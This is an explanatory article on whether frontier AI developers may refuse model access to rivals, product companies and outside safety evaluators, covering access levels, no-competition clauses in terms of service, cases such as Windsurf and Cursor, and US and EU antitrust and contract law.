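# Should frontier AI developers be allowed to deny model access to rivals and outside evaluators?

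## What does it mean to refuse access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one. The best known are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. The developer of a model decides who may use it and on what terms. It usually sells access to anyone who will pay, but it sometimes refuses a customer, such as a competing laboratory, a start-up whose product is too similar to one of the developer's own, or a researcher who wants to find out how the model fails. Competition lawyers call it a refusal to deal when one firm decides not to supply another, or stops supplying it. They were debating when the law should intervene in such cases long before anyone sold access to a language model.

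Developers can refuse access to a model because of where it runs. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine its outputs. The file for a closed model stays on servers that belong to the developer or to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an API or something similar. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives its outputs. Because the customer never holds the model, the developer is selling a service, which it can end by switching off the customer's API key. Any product that relies on that key then stops working.

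Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download, run on their own machines and share. The developer can withhold the next version, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Refusal of access therefore applies almost entirely to closed models.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is a chat account, which lets a person type questions into a website or an app. The user can notice a strange answer and report it, but a chat account is a poor way to measure a model's behavior because the user works by hand and under usage caps.

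An API account lets software send requests to a model automatically. A customer can send thousands of requests and build a product on the answers, and a tester can repeat a question often enough to collect statistics, but the model's safeguards stay on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that testers who have only the commercial version cannot evaluate a model reliably. Guardrails may hide the full extent of the model's capabilities, and caps on the number of requests may leave too few runs to draw a conclusion.

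The next form of access is an API with reduced safeguards. The developer may switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or offer a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to decline harmful requests. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, a tester with an ordinary account cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are working. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards, because a model that has the knowledge could then provide it. A version with reduced safeguards would also be useful to criminals, and Charnock and colleagues raise the case of a malicious evaluator who uses it to help with a cyberattack.

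Developers can also refuse access to the model's internal signals. The easiest to read are reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. These are the intermediate text that a model generates on the way to an answer, and developers often hide or summarise them for ordinary customers. Other signals are numerical. Log-probabilities record how likely the model rated each candidate for the next word or word fragment. Activations are the values inside the network while it processes a request, and gradients show how its output would shift if the weights changed slightly.

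Researchers classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-box* access means sending requests and reading outputs. Charnock and colleagues still count access as black-box when the safeguards are off and the reasoning traces are visible. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and lets testers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). *White-box* access opens the internals fully. Deeper access gives testers better evidence, but it also helps anyone trying to steal the model. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and someone with activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the weights.

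Handing over a model's weights ends the developer's control, for the same reason that publishing them does. A rival would love to have a copy of the weights, but an evaluator mostly needs to run experiments on them and seldom needs a copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer evaluators white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, or can invite them to work on site.

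The last level of access is to embed an evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company and sees its internal systems, and so can observe how the company behaves as well as how the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model. Outsiders cannot check those procedures by querying the finished product.

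Embedded evaluators' access varies a lot. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, plus candid one-on-one conversations with staff. It allows exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had begun to receive what the company calls "employee-like access". OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Where their terms are public, they are narrower. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside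 OpenAI under what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as "scoped rules of access". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site with raw reasoning traces and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that this is not comparable to employee-level access.

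So a higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. A person can work in the developer's office without being able to see the model's weights. Time also matters, since a tester with deep access for three days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month.

### How developers refuse, and whom

A refusal can take the form of a clause in the terms of service. A no-competition clause forbids customers to use a model or its outputs to train or build competing models or products. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a Brookings commentary, documents that all three big developers have some version of this clause. Google's and OpenAI's versions cover competing models. Anthropic's is wider and covers any attempt "to build a competing product or service", which, read literally, includes much of the software industry. The customer still gets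 access on condition that it stays out of certain lines of business, an arrangement lawyers call conditional dealing.

A blunter method is to ban a user's account, sometimes because an automated system has flagged the requests. This is a problem for safety researchers, whose attempts to provoke dangerous answers look to the developer much like those of someone who wants to use the answers. For a large business customer, the equivalent is a terminated contract, which may leave the customer weeks or only hours to move its product to another model. A regional block shuts out everyone in a country, or every firm with owners there, regardless of their conduct. A developer can also limit a release to customers it has chosen. The others don't lose any access they already had, which matters in American case law.

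A developer can also refuse access in part. It can keep a competitor as a customer but give it slower service or later access to new versions, and Brookings treats degraded access as part of the same danger as denied access. A developer may also give an evaluator an ordinary API account but refuse its request to remove the safeguards.

The parties refused access differ more than the forms of refusal do. A rival laboratory trains its own frontier models and wants access to compare them with the competition, to use a good tool, or to distill the developer's model. Developers fear distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival that collects enough answers through an ordinary API account can train on them and reproduce some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

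A product company buys access to frontier models and sells something built on them. It does not train such models itself, or did not when it started. Its supplier becomes a competitor by launching a similar product, as Anthropic did in February 2025 when it launched Claude Code. Cursor, a rival programming tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models. A supplier that competes with its customers can raise their costs or refuse to do business with them, which is called foreclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* discusses foreclosure in connection with mergers between suppliers and their customers.

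Independent researchers usually have no relationship with the developer beyond its public terms. Contracted evaluators can negotiate much deeper access, but the contract can also limit what they publish. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can also lack sufficient access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, lists CAISI alongside Apollo and METR among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

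The categories overlap. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding product, when its rival OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic later cut off OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models on safety as well as on coding and writing. A laboratory that tests a competitor's model for safety is in some sense an outside evaluator, though it has a stake in the results.

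### The antitrust basics

A rival that is refused access would most obviously look to antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) for help. That law does not guarantee any particular firm a supplier. Its purpose, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce it, is to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers.

Most cases depend on an early decision about the *relevant market*, meaning the group of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. A common test is whether one company that controlled the whole group could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often five percent. If too many customers would leave for something outside the group, the group is too narrow. *Market power* is a firm's ability to profitably raise prices or lower quality in that market. Many ordinary businesses have a little. In a 2008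 report that it withdrew a year later, the US Department of Justice gave the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. Monopoly power is the strong form of market power, and it is what matters when a court judges one firm acting alone.

How a court defines the market could decide a case involving AI models. Brookings cites an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion enterprise market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. That suggests three strong firms and no monopolist. If a court defined the market as AI coding tools, the leaders would be Anthropic, Microsoft and Cursor, with roughly equal shares. If it defined the market as a single model, on the theory that some customers cannot do without it, the developer would automatically have a monopoly. All three definitions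 are plausible, and lawyers will argue over which one applies.

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 covers agreements between separate firms that restrain trade. Courts have long read it to ban only unreasonable restraints, so they usually weigh an agreement's actual effects. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, without hearing any justification. Section 2 covers monopolization and attempts at it, and a single firm can violate it. The Department of Justice set out the two elements of monopolization in the same report: having monopoly power in a relevant market, and wilfully acquiring or maintaining that power by something other than a superior product or better business sense. Merely having a monopoly is lawful, and so is charging high prices, according to an older FTC pamphlet, *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct*. Private parties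 who win under either section can collect three times their losses.

Courts are much more lenient with one firm acting alone than with two acting together, and the Supreme Court explained why in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. When a former president of Regal set out to start a competing firm, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that was going to build his mill. The builder backed out, and the mill opened nine months late. A jury found a conspiracy, but only between Copperweld and Regal, its wholly owned subsidiary, and awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court trebled. The Supreme Court threw out the conspiracy finding because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single firm, which cannot conspire with itself.

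The Court also reasoned that hard competition by a single company often looks like a restraint of trade, since an efficient firm hurts an inefficient one by taking its customers. If judges reviewed every such act for reasonableness, companies would compete less hard. An agreement between independent firms is riskier because it removes a separate decision-maker from the market. The Court admitted that this leaves a gap, because a large firm acting alone may do as much damage as two smaller ones acting together, yet escape liability so long as it does not threaten to monopolize. An AI developer with 40% of a market may therefore be able to turn away a rival on its own, even though two developers with 20% each could not safely agree to do the same. A no-competition clause is harder to classify because the developer writes it alone but the customer accepts it, and Section 1 can reach a contract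 between seller and buyer.

European law has a similar split. Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits and voids agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement may be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Its open-ended list of examples does not name refusal to supply, but two entries come close: limiting "markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers", and treating equivalent customers differently so that some are at a competitive disadvantage. The list also includes unfair prices, which an American monopolist may lawfully charge.

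People tend to confuse whether the law now forbids a given refusal with whether it should. According to the Brookings commentary, current American law offers product companies little, because even a monopolist does not necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with a competitor. The commentary nevertheless favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, which would take a new statute that Congress is unlikely to pass. Conversely, developers who agreed among themselves to refuse a customer they all thought dangerous might make the public safer and still face a claim under Section 1. Antitrust law usually won't help an evaluator that does not compete with the developer, since blocking a safety test does not in itself raise anyone's prices or keep a competitor out. Whether a company should be free to sell a model that no outsider has been able to test properly is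 a largely separate question.

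## How have developers used their terms against rivals?

A company that loses access to a frontier model has usually signed a contract that allows the developer to cut it off. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all include a no-competition clause in their standard terms, and some of them also reserve the right to end the contract without a reason. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have used their contracts to cut off competitors, or start-ups that were joining a competitor.

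### What the clauses forbid

The clauses differ on whether they cover only competing models or any competing product. They also differ on whether they restrict any use of the service to develop one, or only what the customer does with the outputs.

Developers also write separate terms for individuals and businesses. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), while businesses agree to OpenAI's services agreement or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. People who build on Google's models agree to Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and its business customers sign SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) with a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development*, an entry on a website that tracks changes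 to such documents, summarizes xAI's consumer terms.

| Terms | What the clause restricts | What the customer may not build |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Outputs | Models that compete with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 version) | Outputs | AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, individuals | The service | Any competing product or service, including AI models |
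| Anthropic, businesses | The service | Any competing product or service, including AI models |
| Google, Gemini API | The service | Models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | Outputs | Any AI model, competing or not, unless the order form allows it |
| ConductAtlas on xAI, individuals | The service and outputs | Competing models or services |

A start-up might sell a coding assistant that runs on a model it buys through an API, without training any models itself. It would comply with OpenAI's and Google's clauses even if it took customers away from their coding tools. Using Claude could breach Anthropic's clause, because the start-up would be building a product that competes with Claude Code. Yet the same contract lets customers power their own products with Claude, and Anthropic has supplied many coding start-ups. It evidently doesn't treat every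 overlap as a breach, so those customers depend on its tolerance. The clause exempts what Anthropic has "expressly approved", though the grammar leaves it unclear whether approval can cover a competing product or only resale.

OpenAI's clause is narrower but still goes beyond distillation. Computer code is also an output, so an engineer at a rival laboratory who asks ChatGPT to fix a bug in a training program has arguably used an output to develop a competing model. The OpenAI business agreement makes two modest exceptions. Customers may train models that sort or classify data, provided they keep them in-house, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. OpenAI has since issued a new version of the agreement, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026). The Brookings commentary from that year still describes a ban on competing models.

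SpaceX's current clause is the strictest about training. A hospital that wanted to train a small internal tool on Grok's answers would need permission in its order form, even though it doesn't compete with SpaceX. An earlier version of the business terms, xAI's *Terms of Service*, also barred customers from using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it, which is close to Anthropic's approach. Google's wording comes from a copy of its terms saved in April 2025, but a May 2026 summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* still lists a ban on developing competing models.

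Companies can't avoid Anthropic's restriction by using Claude through Amazon's cloud. The AWS terms that apply to them, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, repeat it almost word for word.

The contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all give customers ownership of outputs but forbid them to use those outputs in certain ways. The restriction therefore rests mainly on the customer's promise, and someone who finds the same text on a public website has made no such promise. Whether a court would enforce the promise against a customer is a separate question.

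### Ending the contract

A developer may be able to drop a customer without using the no-competition clause. Anthropic can end a commercial contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, and SpaceXSI can do the same if it refunds unused fees. Anthropic can act faster by suspending access as soon as it reasonably believes that a customer is building a competing product, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. It accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. More generally, its terms exclude claims for lost profits and cap most other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

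OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gives the company less freedom. OpenAI can suspend a customer that violates the agreement, and either side can decline to renew. But OpenAI can terminate early only if the customer becomes insolvent, closes, or fails to fix a material breach within 30 days. The agreement also lets a customer that sells substantially all of its business transfer the contract to the buyer on 30 days' notice, while Anthropic's terms require Anthropic's consent to such a transfer. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and these may protect them less than the standard agreement does when their owner changes.

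*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed the standard terms of 86 generative AI products. Newman and Sawicki started with a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and added products that a technology law firm's clients wanted to track, for a total of 101. They excluded one product that had shut down by the time their assistants started collecting terms in January 2025, and another 14 mostly because the company relied on private contracts or the product was cloud infrastructure. At least two assistants read and coded the terms of each remaining product, and Newman and Sawicki settled any disagreements.

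They found that 83 of the 86 products had terms that one party could change without the other's agreement. In 76 cases the terms expressly gave that power to the provider alone, and 47 allowed changes without meaningful notice. So a start-up that finds its supplier's no-competition clause harmless can't count on it staying that way. Anthropic's commercial terms let it make changes that take effect 30 days after it posts them. OpenAI's business agreement is again slightly more favorable to customers, since most updates don't apply to order forms both sides have already signed.

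In the same survey, 47 sets of terms, or 55%, had arbitration clauses, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online contracts in other industries. Twenty-eight of the 47 still let the parties take intellectual property claims to court. The terms for 70 products specified where disputes must be heard, most often Northern California, where many of the companies are based. The terms for 57 left any copyright in the outputs with the user.

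Newman and Sawicki studied copyright terms, dispute terms and the power to change the contract. They had no category for no-competition clauses, so their survey doesn't show how common those clauses are. ConductAtlas labels xAI's ban on competing development "common", counting 282 of 352 platforms, but that category probably includes clauses as different as the ones in the table. Newman and Sawicki also left out the private contracts that large business customers sign, and at least one of the cut-offs below happened under such a contract.

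### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf's programming tool let users choose among several companies' models, and Claude was a popular choice. In the spring of 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for it. Windsurf looked for capacity from other firms that host Claude, and users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

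Anthropic told TechCrunch that it was prioritizing partnerships it expected to last. Two days after Mohan's post, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google hired Mohan and some of Windsurf's researchers, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then got its access to Claude back. These events are better evidence of Anthropic's reasons than the statements are. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic was willing to supply a company with a competing product. The shortage of computing power may have eased by July, but the simpler explanation is that Anthropic objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf.

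### OpenAI, August 2025

On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models. But Anthropic's complaint was that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which came out the following week. Anthropic's spokesperson called this a direct violation of the terms of service.

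OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard practice in the industry to measure progress and improve safety. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two companies were partly arguing about different things. OpenAI defended the testing, which Anthropic said could continue. Anthropic objected to OpenAI's engineers using Claude as a tool while they built a competing model. Its clause plainly covers that use if "access the Services to build a competing product" has its ordinary meaning. The clause applies even if no one trained a model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic did not publicly show that OpenAI had done so.

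The promise about safety testing seems to have had some substance. On 27 August, less than four weeks later, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier that summer. But a rival testing under such a promise still needs the developer's permission, and the developer decides which requests count as evaluation.

### Chinese ownership, September 2025

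Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China and some other countries. On 5 September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or through subsidiaries, by firms based in one of those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also worried that they would help China's military, or use distillation to catch up. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

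This rule applies regardless of how a customer uses the model, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group loses access even if it only uses Claude to answer customers' emails. The rule binds customers because Anthropic includes its policy on supported regions in its commercial terms and can suspend anyone who violates it. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement restricts where customers may use the service and bars dealings with people and companies on government sanctions lists, but it has no general rule about who owns the customer.

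### Cursor, August to November 2026

Cursor was a much bigger target than Windsurf. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion in stock and closed the deal in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract that let Cursor's users choose OpenAI's models, and published its reasons the same day in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The proposed shutoff date was 12 November, which gave Cursor the contract's maximum notice of 76 days. Until then Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it had but would not get new ones, including OpenAI's next model, Astra.

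OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that earlier in 2026 Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The article OpenAI links to for the second claim, from Forbes on 30 April, is about Musk admitting that xAI distilled OpenAI data to train its models. Whether that violated the terms is a legal question, but admitting to distillation comes close to admitting a violation, because OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI also pointed out, fairly, that xAI's terms are similar to its own. SpaceX's current terms on training are stricter than OpenAI's.

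OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse the company of anything, but argued about what its new owner might do. Cursor passes its users' requests to a model and returns the answers, so whoever controls Cursor might be able to collect a great many of them. OpenAI also made a safety argument, saying that as models become more capable, it has a new level of accountability for how customers use them. It linked the mention of Astra to a post on critical cyber capabilities.

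OpenAI had a custom agreement with Cursor that allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of control. If it had let the period pass, it would presumably have needed another ground for cancelling, such as an actual breach. The deadline helps explain OpenAI's decision, but it also meant that OpenAI acted on a prediction, before SpaceX had owned Cursor long enough to do much with OpenAI's models.

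Cursor had other models to offer, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July and made available on every plan. Constantin judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to have. The change first hurt developers who preferred to use OpenAI's models in Cursor. OpenAI acknowledged this and offered to support them through the change, but did not say how many there were. European rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped because, as Constantin notes, they do not protect customers whose provider drops them.

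### What the cases share, and the question of motive

Windsurf and Cursor were both start-ups that built their products on several developers' models. In each case, a competitor of one of those developers bought the start-up or was about to, and the developer withdrew access to its models. Windsurf got less than five days' notice and Cursor got 76. The rule on Chinese ownership applies similar reasoning to a whole class of customers in advance. OpenAI's loss of Claude is the exception, since OpenAI's ownership hadn't changed and Anthropic based its decision on what OpenAI's staff had been doing.

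In every case except the Chinese one, the developer sold products that overlapped with those of the customer or the customer's new owner. Anthropic had Claude Code when it cut off Windsurf and OpenAI. OpenAI sells a coding tool, Codex, and also competes with SpaceX in models. So each refusal could have both protected the developer from misuse of its model and weakened a competitor. The stated reasons don't settle which motive mattered more, because a company with either one would have good reason to cite breaches of contract, scarce capacity or safety.

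Windsurf regained access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer involved, which makes capacity look like a secondary reason for the cutoff. OpenAI's long notice to Cursor is hard to reconcile with a plan to do as much damage as possible, but withholding Astra from the start meant that a competitor's product would fall behind immediately. Firmer conclusions about motive would require internal discussions, usage logs, and evidence of how each developer treated customers that posed a similar risk but didn't compete with it.

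Outsiders rarely see any of that. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business agreement both send most disputes to private arbitration, and Newman and Sawicki found that the terms of 13 of the 86 products required the parties to keep proceedings confidential. The OpenAI agreement of May 2025 also bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A customer that loses access under terms like these may get no public hearing and may not be free to complain, so the known cases are probably those in which one side was famous or wanted publicity.

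## Can a seller forbid its customers to build competitors?

American courts give a developer a lot of freedom to turn a rival away, because it is acting alone. A no-competition clause is part of an agreement, so the customer can argue that the clause is unenforceable or that it unreasonably restrains trade, neither of which a company refused outright can argue. A court could accept either argument even if the developer could lawfully have refused to sell to the customer.

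A customer that wins the first argument could still lose its account. If a court won't enforce the clause, the developer can't collect damages for a breach, but some developers can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Enforceability therefore matters most to a company that has already trained a model on someone else's outputs and fears a lawsuit.

### Who owns the outputs?

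*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that no-competition clauses are the AI terms least likely to hold up in court. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford. They start with copyright because software companies usually rely on it to enforce their licenses. A company that owns the copyright in a program can sue anyone who copies it without permission, including people who never signed anything.

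American copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare chooses the subject and style, but the model determines the rhymes and words. On that view, nobody owns the poem. A user who rewrites it heavily may own the result, but the developer still owns nothing. Most developers have also disclaimed ownership of outputs or assigned any rights in them to the customer. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a developer could not win an infringement suit over its model's outputs.

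Companies that do own their material are in a stronger position. In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct start-up over its use of content from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI litigation. Unlike Westlaw's owner, a developer whose rival has trained on its chatbot's answers probably can't point to copyrighted material.

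### When copyright law overrides a contract

A developer can still sue for breach of contract, since people can make binding promises about information that neither side owns. The customer must have accepted the terms. Ticking a box is enough, and a conspicuous notice beside a sign-in button may be. The harder question is whether federal copyright law displaces, or "preempts", the claim. Contract law is mostly state law, and the Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply that bar even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a state could protect what Congress had deliberately left unprotected.

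Courts disagree about whether a promise not to copy something is equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database of telephone listings on disc and resold the listings online, although the license allowed only noncommercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision, under which a no-competition clause would probably survive.

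The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the other side in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms by displaying the transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that the contract claim was just an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think the case is almost identical to distillation, since a developer would also be using a contract to control text it doesn't own. The comparison is good, but the ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels of the same court.

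William Alsup, a federal judge in California, reached the same result by different reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them. Alsup decided that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive license. Enforcing the terms would also have deprived Bright Data of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and would have let X restrict the use of facts that Congress left free to everyone.

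A no-competition clause has much the same problems. It lets the developer control text that belongs to its customers, if to anyone. It also denies competitors the fair-use argument that developers themselves make when authors and publishers sue them for training on copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this makes developers reluctant to enforce the clause in court. If OpenAI persuaded a court that a website's terms override fair use, the ruling would help every publisher whose terms forbid scraping.

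Most of the large developers are in California, where federal appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. That court's position is unclear, so the outcome of a case there is hard to predict. In 2017 the law professor Guy Rub counted it among the courts that generally let contracts stand, but Henderson and Lemley say it has "perhaps" joined the courts that don't.

### Damages, and people who never signed

Suppose a start-up pays a developer $50,000 for its model's answers and trains a competing model on them. The developer has received its usual price, so its loss is the profit it would have made from customers who later switched to the start-up. To recover that profit, the developer would have to show that they switched because of those answers, and the start-up would reply that it could have trained on something else. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to prove, partly because the developer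 claims no ownership of the text. An injunction against selling the start-up's model would be worth more, but the developer would have to persuade a judge that money was not an adequate remedy.

The developer would have an even weaker case if the start-up had never been its customer and had found the same answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations posted online by researchers or hobbyists. The person who posted them may not have broken a promise either, since developers generally let users share outputs. The developer might have a claim if the start-up had recruited a customer to collect answers for it, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a claim would succeed in many likely scenarios.

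Other legal theories don't solve the seller's problem. The Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so a person with lawful access to a website doesn't commit computer fraud merely by breaking its rules. California's tort of trespass to computers requires actual harm to the machines or to the owner's interest in them. Trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

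A ban may be hardest to enforce against customers abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If so, whoever opened the accounts presumably accepted Anthropic's terms, so the lack of a contract would be less of an obstacle. Anthropic would still need to tie the accounts to the companies and collect any judgment from firms based in China.

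### The case for enforcing the clause

Henderson and Lemley's argument is stronger when a developer imposes terms on the public than when two companies with lawyers negotiate a contract. Judge Alsup said he was concerned with terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, not with an arm's-length deal between sophisticated parties. OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor looks like such a deal. An ordinary API account falls in between, because the customer is a business but accepts standard terms it had no chance to change.

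There is also a reasonable economic argument for enforcement. If a seller can't limit how customers use its product, it may charge everyone more or stop selling to the ones it distrusts. The court in *ProCD* made a similar point when it explained that the license let the company sell its database cheaply to households while charging businesses more. A developer that couldn't enforce a ban on training might hide more of its model's reasoning or screen customers more strictly, which would hurt buyers who never planned to train a model.

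The dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a data analytics company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, shows that a company's terms can matter even when its other claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, reasoning that the anti-hacking statute probably didn't apply to public pages. Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) concludes that scraping public websites can be legal under that statute and still risk liability for breach of contract. hiQ later agreed to a judgment against itself and, according to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), accepted that LinkedIn had suffered irreparable injury and was entitled to a permanent injunction. The judgment isn't a precedent, because the parties agreed to it, and the case involved fake accounts as well as ordinary scraping.

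A more recent suit is closer to an AI developer's situation. Fastcase, which licenses a database of case law, sued the legal AI company Alexi in November 2025. The license limited Alexi to a stated purpose, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Fastcase alleges that Alexi changed its business, used the database to train and run a public research product, and became a competitor. Alexi denies any breach. Proskauer reports that in December Alexi asked the court to preserve its access during the case, arguing that the contract allowed it to generate research memos with AI models.

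Fastcase sells data rather than access to a model, and it has added claims under trade secret and trademark law. But court opinions are in the public domain, so the case could test how far a business can restrict a licensee's use of material it mostly doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley found that AI developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never sued for damages or an injunction.

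### Copyright misuse and California law

Courts have long distrusted licenses that keep customers out of a whole field. *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990) concerned software for designing the steel dies that cut and crease cardboard boxes. Lasercomb's standard license barred licensees from developing any die-making software for 99 years. Another company, which had not signed the standard license, copied the program, removed its protections and sold it as its own. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless refused to let Lasercomb enforce its copyright until Lasercomb had stopped using the restriction and the restriction's effects had worn off. The court reasoned that copyright gave Lasercomb control over its own program, but Lasercomb was using it to suppress other people's independent work.

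This doctrine, called copyright misuse, does not require proof of an antitrust violation. However, it is a defense to copyright infringement claims, so it would not directly help a customer sued for breach of contract. If Henderson and Lemley are right that outputs have no copyright, developers are not subject to a rule that courts designed to restrain copyright owners. A customer could still cite *Lasercomb* as evidence of public policy, which courts sometimes use to strike down contract terms.

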